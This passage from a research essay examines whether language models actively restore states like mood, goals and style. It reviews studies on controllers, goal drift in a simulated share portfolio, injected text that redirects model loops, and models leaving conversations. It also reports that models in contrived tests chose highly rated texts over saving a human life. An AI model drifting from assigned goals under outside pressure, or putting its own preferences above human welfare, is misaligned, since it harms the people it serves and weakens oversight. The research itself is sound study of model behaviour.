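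Drift researchers could also use this approach, fitting their line to some conversations and predicting the turns of others. If the plain average predicts just as well, there is no reason to assume a restoring force. If the line predicts better, one turn affects or at least resembles the next, but that doesn't show that the model is correcting its drift.

### Two systems with a known state

Nobody knows what rule, if any, governs how a language model's mood changes. Two engineered systems are useful for calibration because they keep a mood variable in ordinary software and update it by a published rule. We can therefore check what their recovery seems to show against the rule itself.

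One is the system that Subaharan built around a model with 7 billion parameters. At each turn, a sentiment analyser based on a word list scores the exchange, a rule updates the mood, and the software describes the new mood in the model's prompt. The simplest rule is

mood(next) = mood + *α*(sentiment − mood).

Subaharan set *α* to 1, so the mood copies the latest sentiment score and has no target. The mood still recovered in all five runs once the scripted user became conciliatory at turn 14, so a system without a target can pass a recovery test.

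Two other versions gave the mood momentum, so that it kept part of its previous speed and direction. With a momentum coefficient of 0.8, the mood also recovered at turn 14, but with 0.95 it did not recover within the 25 turns because it changed more slowly. If sentiment stays constant, the mood swings around it, and a full swing takes about 14 turns at 0.8 and 28 at 0.95. The script ended too early to show where the slower mood would have settled.

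The version with no stored mood didn't recover in any run either, but its score stayed close to zero throughout. Subaharan's criterion for recovery requires only a positive score after the lowest one, so a conversation that the hostility barely affected gets the same result as one whose mood stayed negative.

The other system is a controller that is supposed to keep chat models calm under attack, which Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, tested with four recent models. A small model rates the intensity *I* of each user message from 0 to 1, and its valence *v* from −1 for hostile to 1 for friendly. Ordinary code then updates a variable called arousal:

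arousal(next) = arousal + *gI* max(0, −*v*) − *d*,

where *g* and *d* are constants and the result has to stay within fixed limits. When arousal is high, the software tells the chat model to respond to the evidence and not to mirror the hostility. It also makes the sampling less random where the model allows this.

In the scripted conversations, the user attacked the model from turn 4 to turn 7 and then apologised. With GPT-5.5, arousal fell from 0.29 to 0.22 to 0.14 over the last three turns, and followed a similar course with the other models. Sharma considers this decay the clearest evidence that the system is a closed control loop.

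But the rule has no term for the model's replies. Once the user stops being hostile, the middle term is zero and *d* brings arousal down, even if the model is still quarrelling. A closed loop would have to measure the calmness it is meant to control. The decay here comes from the code subtracting *d*, and would look much the same with any chat model attached.

Sharma's record of failed versions is more informative than the decay. In one version, arousal returned to normal but the replies stayed defensive until Sharma added an instruction that the tension was over. An internal state can therefore recover without the behaviour, so measuring only the state can mislead. In another trial, a software fault kept arousal from rising at all, yet the results still met the criteria for success. Sharma attributes this to the calm default instructions and the lower randomness. A fixed instruction to stay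 calm might therefore account for much of the result, but Sharma had not yet tested this.

### Recovery after a disturbance and resistance during it

In Sharma's conversations, there was often little to recover from. During the attacks, judge models gave Gemini 3.5 Flash an average reactivity score of 1.00, the calmest possible, with the controller and about 3.7 without it. With the controller, the model resisted the disturbance while it lasted, which is different from recovering after it stopped.

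In a passive system, the same number governs both. Let *x* be the deviation from the usual level, and let a hostile user add a push *h* at every turn:

*x*(next) = *φx* + *h*.

The deviation settles at *h*/(1 − *φ*). With *φ* = 0.6 and *h* = 4, it rises through 4, 6.4 and 7.8 toward 10. If the user then becomes neutral, it falls back through 6 and 3.6. A system that recovers slowly also resists poorly, so we can infer one from the other.

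A controller can break this link by accumulating its correction. Suppose the system strengthens its correction each turn by a tenth of the current deviation. Under the same push, the deviation goes 4, 6, 6.6, 6.3, 5.5, 4.5 and on towards zero, even while the push continues. When the push stops, the accumulated correction carries the system past its usual level. In the garden conversation, the model would grow more soothing until calm returned, and would then be too soothing for a few turns after the user cheered up.

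A passive system can also overshoot, but under a constant push it settles away from its usual level. The main alternative explanation is that repeated insults lose their effect. This would also restore calm during the attack, but it would not explain overly solicitous replies afterwards. An experiment should therefore include both a long disturbance and a neutral period after it.

Most studies measure only drift or only recovery. In Ko and Geiping's debates, the partner stayed until the end, so we know how far each model moved towards its partner but not whether it would have moved back after the partner left.

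Experiments with assigned goals have come closer. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated share portfolio with a goal such as maximising profits. The models then received news articles and emails that promoted an opposing goal, such as cutting emissions, but did not order a change. A model can resist this pressure by repeating its earlier purchases, so resistance alone doesn't show that it is actively maintaining its goal.

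In a second setting, the model had to pursue the other goal first and then switch to its main one, so it failed if it repeated its earlier purchases. All four models drifted more after a longer first phase, as would be expected if they were merely continuing their earlier behavior.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. They then gave each newer model the record of 30 steps in which the older GPT-4o mini had drifted from the profit goal, and let the newer model continue for ten more steps under the same pressure. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

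This recovery is better evidence of correction than any of the slopes. Continuation of the recent behaviour can't explain it, because the pressure continued throughout, the recent transcript favoured further drift, and the score could return to zero only through the model's own trades. However, the system prompt still stated the goal, so a fixed tendency to obey that prompt might be enough to explain the recovery. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt explicitly said that the goal applied to shares it already held.

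Other models failed a version of the switching test by spending each quarter's new money on the right shares while keeping the wrong ones they already had. Active maintenance would have required them to check the whole portfolio and correct it.

### Timing, twins and the source of the correction

A drift study can help answer the question if it meets three conditions. First, disturbances must come at random times. Suppose an experimenter sends a reminder whenever *D* rises above 20, in a conversation where *D* varies independently from turn to turn around an average of 15. At the next turn *D* will average 15 even if the reminder does nothing. Dongre and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the turns in advance. But if an insult always comes at turn 6, we can't tell whether the model responds to it differently early and late in a conversation. And if an apology always follows eight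 turns later, we can't separate recovery at that point from the effect of the apology.

The study also needs undisturbed twins, which are copies of the conversation that continue without the disturbance. *Reset Is Not Recovery* uses such a twin for comparison on each question. After a user had insisted on a wrong answer and then asked the model to ignore this, Qwen2.5-7B gave that answer a probability of 0.107 in a test of common misconceptions. The probability in the twin was 0.096, so the recovery was almost complete. On a harder test, Mistral-7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.75, compared with 0.09 in the twin. The experiment computed these probabilities directly. A study that samples replies instead needs enough twins to estimate the stochastic floor, or researchers will mistake chance differences for lasting effects.

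In the five cases with large lasting effects, the experimenters also removed the user's pressure in stages. The average gap from the twin fell from 0.46 to 0.41 and then to 0.28, and it vanished only when all the pressure was gone. This fits continuation well, but the transcripts contained the model's own wrong answers as well as the user's claims, and the experiment couldn't separate their effects.

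The remaining condition, evidence that the model's own replies help correct the drift, is therefore the hardest to meet. After the insult, the experimenter could keep the user's messages the same in every copy of the conversation and replace the model's next three replies with bland ones in half of the copies. If the fourth reply is equally calm in both halves, the model's earlier replies weren't needed for the recovery. If it is calmer where the model wrote its own replies, they contributed, but this could also happen through mere continuation, because calm text leads to more calm text. To distinguish active maintenance from continuation, the experimenter would need a partner whom soothing no longer calms, such as the scripted one whose scoring rule changes halfway.

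## Injecting text into a running conversation

An experimenter who inserts text into a running conversation can choose when a departure happens and how large it is, and can compare the result with copies that never received the text. A drift study can only observe departures that arise on their own. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, used inserted text to measure how much it takes to move a settled loop, and whether the loop stays moved.

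In the main experiment, OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini continued a short seed text for 30 steps. At each step it wrote up to 120 tokens, which the software added to the running text. At step 15 the software instead added a passage from a late step of another run, so the passage resembled something the model might have written itself. These passages were 5 to 400 tokens long at first and up to 3,000 in later runs. Nobody wrote them to attack the model, although Kaplanski calls them adversarial.

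Kaplanski located each run by converting its last 4,000 characters, about six or seven outputs, into a list of numbers and sorting these lists into 12 clusters, each a proxy for a basin. The clusters differ mainly in register, with sentimental storytelling in one and policy discussion in another, for example.

### Four ways to count a departure

Suppose a run is in cluster 3 just before the injection. It jumps to cluster 7 at the injection and ends in cluster 5, where its undisturbed twin also ends. Whether the injection "worked" depends on the measure:

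- *Raw switching* is how often a disturbed run and its twin end in different clusters. Our run doesn't count, because both ended in cluster 5.
- *Net switching* is the rate of raw switching minus the stochastic floor.
- *Retained escape* from the source basin requires a run to change cluster at the injection and to end outside its old cluster. Our run counts.
- *Persistence* in the new basin requires a run to change cluster at the injection and still be in that same new cluster at the end. Our run doesn't count, because it moved on from 7 to 5.

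Retained escape and persistence bear more directly on recovery because they follow one run through time. Raw switching only compares the run's ending with its twin's, so a difference may come from the twin drifting.

### How much text moves a loop

Two undisturbed runs from the same seed text ended in different clusters 34.7% of the time, and this rate is the stochastic floor. Kaplanski gives a confidence interval of 31% to 39%, based on 600 ordered pairs of runs. But four runs from each of 50 seed texts make only 300 different pairs, so the calculation counts each pair twice and the real uncertainty is larger.

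The raw switching rate rose from 41.5% with 20 injected tokens to 51% with 50 and 67% with 400. The estimated number of tokens needed to switch half of the runs is 36, 41 or 52, depending on how the curve is fitted, and Kaplanski settles on about 40. The interval around the last estimate is wide, from 8.5 to 242 tokens, because there were only five families of seed text and they responded very differently. In a smaller pilot with ten runs per family, 200 tokens switched 90% of the philosophical runs and 30% of the creative ones.

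The threshold of 40 tokens, about two sentences, overstates how easily the loop can be moved, because the floor accounts for 35 of the 50 percentage points of switching at that length. Net switching peaked at 32 points, with 400 tokens, and never reached the 50 points that Kaplanski defined as a half effect.

That mark is a demanding one, since raw switching would have to reach about 85%. We can estimate the effect differently by supposing that the injection makes a fraction *e* of runs end away from their twins for certain, while the rest differ from them at the usual rate. Then

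0.67 = *e* + 0.347(1 − *e*),

which gives *e* = 0.49. On this reading, 400 tokens redirected about half of the runs.

The effect depended strongly on the passage's content. In the pilot, passages from other runs switched 54% of runs, while an off-topic encyclopaedia-style paragraph switched 24% and random words 18%. The last two figures are below the floor that Kaplanski later measured, so there is no sign that unrelated text moved the loop. This resistance could reflect active maintenance, but it is also what continuation would produce if a long story influences the output more than one stray paragraph does.

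Kaplanski also ran a dialogue in which gpt-4o-mini played both a curious user and a helpful assistant. The raw switching rate was 62% with 5 tokens of injected neutral text, 70% with 20 and 58% with 400, showing no consistent increase with more text. Kaplanski concludes that the dialogue is easy to redirect. However, 5 tokens are only three or four words, and a rate that starts high and doesn't rise with more text may reflect a high stochastic floor. The 35% floor was measured in the continuation loop and could be much too low for dialogue.

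All of this comes from one author's work with one small model. A partial replication on another, gpt-4.1-nano, found a similar contrast between passages from other runs and random words (38% versus 18%), but did not remeasure the floor, the dose curve or persistence.

### When the disturbance drops out of memory

Of the 200 runs that received 400 tokens, 69 changed cluster at the injection. By the end, 32 of these were still in the new cluster, 24 had moved to yet another, and 13 had returned to the old one, which does not necessarily mean that they recovered.

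Kaplanski suggests a more mundane reason for the weak persistence. The software kept only the most recent 12,000 characters, so newer text would eventually push out the injected passage, and the loop would drift back to its usual state. When Kaplanski let the loop keep its full history, retained escape passed 50% at about 400 tokens and reached 75–80% by 1,500.

The same thing could happen in the garden conversation. If the software kept only the last six messages, the insult would drop out of the model's input after three exchanges. All three explanations would then predict calm, just as they do when an experimenter deletes the insult. A return to the old state is evidence of restoration only while the disturbance is still in the model's input.

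It is less clear that forgetting explains Kaplanski's own results. The table compares the two memories, and its last column shows the share of jumped runs that ended outside their old cluster.

| Memory | Injected tokens | Jumped | Retained escape | Persistence | Escape among jumped runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 characters | 400 | 34.5% | 28% | 16% | 81% |
| Full history | 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% | 78% |
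| Full history | 1,000 | 90% | 69% | 41% | 77% |
| Full history | 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% | 84% |
| Full history | 2,000 | 96% | 74% | 32% | 77% |
| Full history | 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% | 81% |

The 28% in the top row is calculated from the counts above, (32 + 24)/200. Kaplanski reports about 36%, which can't refer to the same clusters because only 34.5% of the runs jumped.

About four in five runs that jumped stayed out of their old cluster, with either memory and at every dose. So full history raised the escape rate at 400 tokens because more runs jumped. Forgetting can't explain this difference, because nothing had yet dropped out of the shorter memory when the runs jumped. The running text was only about 10,000 characters long at that point, and 400 tokens add roughly 1,600. A likelier cause is that Kaplanski sorted the two experiments into clusters separately.

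The injected passage probably also stayed in memory until the end. If 4,000 characters hold six or seven outputs, 12,000 hold about 19, and only 14 outputs followed the injection. Most of the original text dropped out. Kaplanski never tried the shorter memory with more than 400 tokens, where forgetting would have mattered more.

At high doses, we learn little even from the jump. A 1,000-token passage fills all 4,000 characters that Kaplanski measured, so the "new cluster" describes only the injected text, not the model's response to it. This may partly explain why persistence falls from 51% to 32% and then rises to 41%. When Kaplanski waited three more steps before recording the new cluster, the dip shrank by about half, and when the runs continued for another 50 steps, it shrank by 73%.

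Retained escape also needs its own floor, because undisturbed runs may also leave their step-14 cluster by the end. Without subtracting the share that do, we can only treat 75–80% as an upper limit on what the injection caused.

Keeping the full history removes the risk of false recovery, but it also leaves every retracted remark in the model's context. *Lost with a Map* (2026) found in eight models that information from earlier in a dialogue can still affect behaviour after the user has replaced it. A test of recovery therefore should not assume that a user's apology cancels an earlier insult.

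### Overwriting the state

A different artefact makes a loop look unable to recover. It arises in loops where each output replaces the previous one instead of adding to it, as when an agent's software swaps its notes for a new summary. Kaplanski ran two such loops, one that paraphrased the text at each step and one that summarised and then negated it. After an injection of 80 or 200 tokens, 90–98% of the runs switched.

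This apparent extreme fragility follows from the set-up. The injected passage replaced the model's output and became the entire next state, so the model had nothing of the old state to return to.

Kaplanski therefore compared this *overwriting* with *inserting*, where the software shows the model the passage for one output, then discards the passage and keeps the output. Each rate below comes from 50 runs.

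| Loop | Tokens | Overwrite | Insert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, text accumulates | 80 | 54% | 40% |
| Continue, text accumulates | 200 | 70% | 36% |
| Paraphrase, text replaced | 80 | 92% | 32% |
| Paraphrase, text replaced | 200 | 98% | 18% |
| Summarise and negate, text replaced | 80 | 90% | 18% |
| Summarise and negate, text replaced | 200 | 92% | 12% |

Most of the apparent fragility disappears when the passage is inserted. In the loop that accumulates text, the insert rates are so close to the 35% floor that the passage may have had no effect. In the other two loops, the gap of 60 to 80 points shows how much of the switching came from the software's rule for updating the text.

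Inserting a passage also has a weakness, because the passage is gone after one step and a later return to the old state proves as little as it would with a truncated memory. In a chat, an experimenter who writes a hostile reply in the model's name, or prefills a reply with off-topic text, overwrites part of the transcript and should leave the earlier turns in place. A hostile user message avoids the problem because it adds to the transcript without replacing anything the model wrote.

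### Instructions that make a loop converge

A loop can settle into a stable pattern even without memory of an earlier state. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. As mentioned earlier, the texts alternated between two versions, with each text closer to the one two rounds back than to the one just before it.

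They scored this on a scale where 1 means that every text is identical to the one two rounds back. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama-3-70B 0.60. Polishing, clarifying, and translating back and forth gave similar cycles. Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to these tasks being reversible, in the sense that if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is usually a good paraphrase of B. Their procedure probably contributed too, because they kept the most probable of ten candidates at each round, which favours stock wording.

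Choosing at random among four versions of the prompt did not break the cycles, and neither did alternating between four different models. Each step received only the previous text, so no model could have compared the present wording with an earlier one. This is a very pure form of passive attraction, yet to someone who saw only the text, it could look as if something was defending the pattern. Robustness to disturbance is therefore weak evidence of active maintenance.

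Tacheny (2025) argues in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* that the instruction determines whether a loop converges. The small model deepseek-r1:8b ran two loops of 50 steps, starting from a sentence about music connecting people across cultures. In the first loop, the prompt asked it to make the sentence slightly more fluent while preserving its meaning. Successive sentences had similarities of 0.82 to 0.95, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, and from about step 20 they stayed in one tight group. In the second loop, the prompt asked for a one-sentence summary followed by a negation of its main idea. Similarity mostly fluctuated between 0.2 and 0.6, and no stable group formed.

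That is one run of each loop on one model, and Kaplanski's results complicate it. With gpt-4o-mini, the loop that summarised and negated was the most repetitive of the main loops. Kaplanski attributes this to form, because the outputs settled into a template of summary plus antithesis while their content still depended on the seed text. Whether a loop converges therefore depends on the measure used as well as the instruction.

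An ordinary chat also contains standing instructions, such as a system prompt that asks for friendly and practical advice. If the conversation returns to friendly advice after a disturbance, the reason may be that the instruction influences every reply, just as the request for fluency led every sentence towards the same phrasing. Experimenters should therefore also run the test without the instruction.

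### Is a state harder to leave than to enter?

A state that something holds in place might be easier to enter than to leave. Kelly, in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, proposes to measure this with an asymmetry coefficient,

*A* = *R*<sub>out</sub>/*R*<sub>in</sub>,

where *R*<sub>in</sub> is the smallest push that brings a model into a mode of behaviour and *R*<sub>out</sub> is the smallest push that gets it out again. Kelly would push by activation steering and detect the mode with a probe, but suggests that the number of tokens or repeated interventions should give the same ordering. This is a proposal, and Kelly reports no measurements.

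Kelly uses the coefficient to separate four accounts of why a mode lasts:

- If the model only responds to its context, entering and leaving should be equally hard, so *A* is about 1.
- If training reinforced some modes more than the ways out of them, *A* should exceed 1 for modes such as refusal and apology, but not for neutral ones such as verbosity.
- If the model's own recent text keeps the mode going, *A* should exceed 1, and the mode should fade gradually as the pushing continues.
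- If the mode is a basin with a barrier around it, *A* should exceed 1 even for neutral modes. Small pushes should then do little until a large enough one ends the mode abruptly.

Kelly would test neutral modes first, because an asymmetry there can't come from what training reinforced. This is a sensible order, but the size of *A* depends on where the experimenter sets the threshold for the mode. Suppose an ordinary conversation has a calmness of 0.3, a very calm one has 0.8, and calmness is equally easy to raise or lower. If "calm" begins at 0.6, it takes a push of 0.3 to enter the mode and 0.2 to leave, so *A* is 0.67. If it begins at 0.5, the pushes are 0.2 and 0.3, and *A* is 1.5, even though the conversation behaves the same way. Kelly does say that the shape of the exit matters more than the ratio, which partly answers this objection.

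Kelly's strongest test is for path dependence. Two conversations reach what looks like the same state by different routes, and the experimenter checks whether one is harder to dislodge from that state. This test is less decisive for a chat model because the transcript is the model's only information about the conversation. The two conversations can differ in resistance only if their texts differ, and then the model could show that difference by merely continuing each text.

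None of the four accounts describes active maintenance. A marble in a deep bowl with a steep rim would meet all of Kelly's criteria for a basin, so the coefficient could at most help distinguish continuation from passive attraction.

### A worked design for a chat model

The scripted partner described earlier can keep disturbing the conversation while the model responds, and it can give the model several ways to return the conversation to its earlier state. Here the partner disturbs the conversation's style instead of its mood.

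The model and the partner plan a vegetable garden for ten turns in plain, friendly language. Then the partner gradually begins to write like a legal contract. Its program stores a level of legal language from 0 to 10, adds 1 at every turn, and writes a message at that level. Certain replies lower the level by 3. There are four possible routes back:

- asking the partner to write plainly
- restating the partner's message in everyday words
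- asking a practical question about the garden
- making a joke.

For the first ten turns of pushing, all four routes work, and the experimenter notes which one the model uses most. For the next 20 turns, that route stops working. The program picks one of the other three at random, and only that one lowers the level during those turns. The model must keep its replies to two sentences so that it can't easily use every route at once. A rule fixed in advance determines which route each reply used.

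Suppose a model restates things in half of its replies out of habit and never lowers the level any other way. The level then changes by 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 per turn on average, so it stays near 0, which looks like excellent control. When restating stops working, the level rises by 1 every turn until it reaches 10.

If the model instead uses one of the other three routes at random in each reply, it will pick the working one a third of the time. The average change per turn is then 1 − 3/3 = 0, so the level stays about the same on average. A model that finds the working route and keeps using it lowers the level by 2 per turn and can take it from 9 to 0 in five turns. By the standard of Powers's test, the level should then stay at or below 1, a tenth of what it would reach without opposition.

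Each conversation splits into four branches after the tenth turn, one of which has the pushing partner. The model sees the full history in every branch. The experimenter has to make sure that the software doesn't summarise old turns and that it sends back any earlier reasoning the model can use.

In the *undisturbed* branch, the partner keeps chatting plainly. Several runs from the same starting point give the stochastic floor. If the floor is 35%, an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% requires about 170 conversations per branch. Repeated runs are still necessary when random sampling is turned off. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated 60 edited conversations with the sampling temperature at zero, and only 43 of the edits had the same kind of effect (better, worse or none) in all three runs.

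The *neutral* branch inserts messages of the same length at the same turns, but about something irrelevant, such as the colour of the shed. Extra conversation can affect a model even when it changes nothing of substance. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), clarifications that did not change the task or the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 4.4 points across eight models. Accuracy fell by 8.1 points when the user proposed a change and then rejected it, so more than half of that loss might have come from the extra discussion alone.

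The *replay* branch is the control described earlier, in which a fresh copy of the model receives the partner's recorded messages. In a similar test on task conversations, Li and colleagues replayed the user's messages but replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". The average score rose by 2.7 points, with a 22-point rise on tasks that required function calls and a 13-point fall on coding tasks. A model's own earlier text can thus improve or worsen its performance. Making the same replacement here would show how much the plain style depends on the model's earlier plain replies.

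The three explanations predict the following:

| Part of the experiment | Continuation | Passive attraction | Active maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner pushes, every route works | Replies become more legalistic as such text accumulates | Replies stay plain, and the level stays low if a habit happens to be a route | Level stays low |
| Neutral messages of equal length | Little change in style | Little change in style | Little change and no attempts at correction |
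| Usual route stops working | Level climbs | Level climbs and the same habit continues | Level climbs, then falls when the model finds the working route |
| Program picks a different working route | No effect on which route the model prefers | No effect on which route the model prefers | Preference follows the working route |
| Replay to a fresh copy | Same drift in style | Same habits | No consistent preference for the route that worked in the original |

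The random choice of route matters most. A model that moves from restating to joking because it has both habits would show the same preferences whichever route the program had picked. A model might also repeat whatever it wrote last, as continuation predicts, so the experimenter should compare how often it repeats a route after the level has fallen and after it has risen. If it repeats successful routes 80% of the time and failed ones 20%, the result of the previous attempt is affecting the next one. The model could be following a very simple rule, hardly more complex than that of Ashby's homeostat, but this would meet the definition of active maintenance.

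A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the model might treat the legal style as the user's choice and so not oppose it. The experimenter should therefore repeat the pushing branch with a system prompt to keep the whole conversation in plain language. If the model finds the working route only with that prompt, the design can detect active maintenance, and the model wasn't maintaining the plain style on its own.

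## Letting the model choose, pay for or leave a state

The scripted partner in the garden tests whether a model finds a new way to restore a state when its usual way stops working. Researchers can also let the model choose whether to stay in the state. A model that maintains a state should be willing to give something up to keep it and should turn down a chance to leave. A recovery curve doesn't show either behavior, because it only records how fast the state came back.

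A model that chooses calm whatever the price may be doing so out of habit, not because it is strongly directed towards calm. For example, it might give the calm reply 60% of the time both when the reply is free and when it costs half the points in a task. It would be more informative if the model often paid a low price and paid less often as the price rose. An experiment therefore needs several prices, charged in something the model otherwise pursues.

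The method comes from research on animals. In one experiment, described in Scientific American, researchers gave hermit crabs electric shocks of varying voltage and noted how strong a shock made them abandon their shells. In 2024, a team including the philosopher Jonathan Birch adapted the idea to language models, which could score points by accepting a described pain. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) reports that several models gave up points as the described pain or pleasure became more intense.

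That is the right kind of pattern, but the prompt only described the pain. A model could work out what a person in pain would do and answer accordingly, as it would for a character in a story. Later experiments used real messages for models to read, conversations they could leave, or changes to their activations.

### Four rooms of letters

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what three Claude models said they liked with what they then chose. They first asked each model what it would like to talk about, 100 times in each of three wordings, and picked out the recurring topics. They then placed the model in a virtual environment with four rooms off a hallway. Each room held 20 letters addressed to the model, on one of four themes:

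- the interests the model had stated
- coding problems
- repetitive tasks, such as making lists
- criticism and belittling remarks.

After a tour of the rooms, the model could enter one, read a letter, go back to the hallway or wait. The software shuffled the themes between rooms for each session, so a habit of entering room 2 could not be mistaken for an interest in philosophy.

Each model had ten sessions without coins, ten with entry fees and ten with rewards. The fees and rewards began after the fourth letter. In the fee sessions, the model received 200 coins. Entering the room of stated interests cost 20 coins, the criticism room cost 2, and each of the other two rooms cost 10. In the reward sessions, entering the room of stated interests earned 2 coins and entering the criticism room earned 20. The table gives the average share of letters each model read from the room of stated interests.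 A share of 25% would mean no preference.

| Model | No coins | Entry fees | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Without coin rewards, the stated preferences of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 matched what they chose to read. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had named favourite topics but read almost equally from every room. With rewards, Sonnet 4 still said it preferred philosophy, but it read 4.6 critical letters per session and only 2.5 on its stated interests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly entered and left the criticism room and collected an average of 1,150 coins per session.

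Tagliabue and Dung conclude that Opus 4 balanced costs and rewards in a way that reflects coherent preferences. Fees did shift its choices in the expected direction. It read more than twice as many of the cheap critical letters (4.4 per session instead of 2.0), but it still read most from its favourite room.

However, Opus 4 had to give up very little. The fee was for entering a room, so 20 coins could buy all 20 letters. In the eight fee sessions with a recorded balance, it finished with an average of 154 of its 200 coins. The coins had no other use, and Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they gave the models no reason to save or spend them. They also point out that Opus 4 began 80% of the fee sessions in its favourite room, but the first four letters were free, so this isn't evidence about its willingness to pay.

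Continuation may also explain some of the choices. During the tour, each model wrote a sentence or two about every room, and the software showed it these notes before each decision. A model that had described the philosophical letters more warmly may have chosen that room because its own notes praised it. Replacing the notes with neutral descriptions would test this.

One result hints at plasticity. When its favourite room seemed unavailable, Sonnet 4 sometimes went to the criticism room, reasoning that the letters there also allowed philosophical discussion. This looks like a second route to the same topic, but whenever coins were used, the criticism room was also the best deal, which could explain the choice. An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping every room at the same price, moving the philosophical letters to another room halfway through a session, and seeing whether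 the model follows them.

### Giving the model a way out

A simpler test lets the model end the conversation. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues first estimated how much models like different kinds of conversation. According to Williams's *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), they showed a model two transcripts, formatted as if it had taken part in both, and asked which experience had made it "more happy / less sad". They turned the choices of 56 models into scores. On the Center for AI Safety's published scale, positive personal reflection scores 2.30, creative or intellectual work 1.32 and tedious tasks −0.33. Jailbreaking, where a user tries to talk the model out of its rules, scores lowest, at −1.63.

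The researchers then told models they could call a function to end the conversation at any point. Models were more likely to call it in conversations with lower scores, although Williams notes that the correlation was much stronger in some models than others.

This is closer to a test of active maintenance than the scores alone, because the model has to act to leave. Williams's alternative explanation is that models have learned which requests are inappropriate, and that judgement could lead them both to end a conversation and to call it sad. One way to check is to compare two tasks with similar published scores, producing low-quality text for search engines (−1.17) and assisting deception or fraud (−1.13). Models should leave both about equally often if they are leaving what they rate as unpleasant, but leave the fraud much more often if they are leaving what they judge inappropriate.

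Williams also points out that the models had no way to get more of a conversation they rated highly. A claim that a model maintains a pleasant state needs evidence that the model would act to prolong it, because a model could leave unpleasant conversations and have no preference among the rest.

The closest test in the Center for AI Safety's work is a hypothetical choice. Researchers trained short texts to get the highest possible ratings from models, and in contrived settings models chose such a text over saving a human life. This would be an extraordinary sacrifice, but the researchers had trained the texts to win hypothetical comparisons, so the result may only show how far training can push an answer. No model had to give up anything in an actual conversation.

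Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, gave three small open models a way to leave real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Depending on the experiment, the model could leave by calling a tool, by writing a set phrase, or by saying so when asked whether it wanted to. Models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations. Ensign and colleagues put the true range lower, at 0.06–7%, partly because the direct question produced many false exits.

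The other reason for the lower estimate is that models left up to four times as often when the previous reply came from a different model. The user's message was the same in these comparisons, so the text of the reply affected the decision to leave. Imitation doesn't seem to fully explain this, because the models that wrote the replies left much less often themselves.

Some exits are hard to explain as reactions to inappropriate content. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes left after a user had correctly pointed out its mistake, and models also left over harmless but disgusting subjects. Leaving also differed from refusing. Models left without refusing in up to 13% of the real conversations, and jailbreaks tended to make refusals rarer and exits more common.

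But the prompts that a model left also varied substantially with the method of leaving. This matters for plasticity, because a model that is trying to get away from a certain kind of conversation should leave it whether it has to call a tool or write a phrase. Ensign and colleagues reply that human preferences also change with the wording of a question. That is true, and the models may still have preferences of some kind, but preferences that change in this way make it harder to argue that the exits serve one stable target.

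In deployed products, a model's instructions largely determine when it leaves a conversation. Microsoft instructed its Bing chatbot to end the conversation whenever there was tension with the user. Anthropic lets Claude end some chats, but only as a last resort after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks. If Claude stays in an abusive chat, it may just be following that instruction.

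### Leaving before the bliss

Instances of Claude that could end their open-ended conversations usually did so before the spiritual stage, which counts against the idea that they were seeking it. In Bowman and Fish's interview, Fish suggested that the models may not want to reach that stage and do so only because the conversation has to continue. As another possible explanation, he compared them with people, most of whom don't pursue transcendent states even though they have heard of them. Bowman said that the models usually finish their subject, reach "a natural stopping point", thank each other, and only then enter the blissful state.

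Fish gave no figures, and an early exit is limited evidence of avoidance because conversations can end early for other reasons. Suppose a conversation has a 5% chance of ending at every turn, whatever the subject. It then has a 0.95³⁰, or 21%, chance of reaching turn 30, so about four in five conversations would end before the spiritual stage was well under way, even if the models had no tendency to avoid it.

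It would be more useful to know how the rate of leaving changes during the conversation:

| Explanation | When the model should leave |
|---|---|
| It seeks the bliss state | Less often as spiritual themes appear |
| It avoids the bliss state | More often as spiritual themes appear |
| It is being polite | Just after thanks and goodbyes, on any subject |
| The conversation has reached a natural close | When there is nothing left to say, on any subject |

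A model may leave a conversation out of politeness or because the conversation has reached a natural close. The two usually coincide, but an experimenter can separate them. If the partner thanks the model warmly while a tax question is still unfinished, only a model that leaves out of politeness should exit. If the partner raises a new subject just after the goodbyes, a model that was leaving because there was nothing left to discuss should stay.

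Sonnet 4's behaviour in the rooms fits the natural close best. In some sessions it wrongly concluded that it had read every letter, stopped reading, and wrote one diary entry after another about a peaceful sense of completion. Tagliabue and Dung call this a "bliss loop". The software prompted Sonnet 4 for a diary entry every 30 seconds and kept only its last 100 actions, so it may have lost track of the remaining letters and had little else to write about. It is therefore unclear whether Sonnet 4 chose this state, even though it was free to do something else.

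Leaving early also can't show what a model would do once in the bliss state. A new instance has no memory of earlier bliss conversations and may not expect an opening exchange about consciousness to lead there. To test maintenance, an experimenter could restore a conversation at turn 30 and let the model continue, change the subject or stop. The model needs the option to change the subject because stopping ends the whole conversation, and it may object to only part of it, such as the emoji.

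### Praising a state and steering towards it

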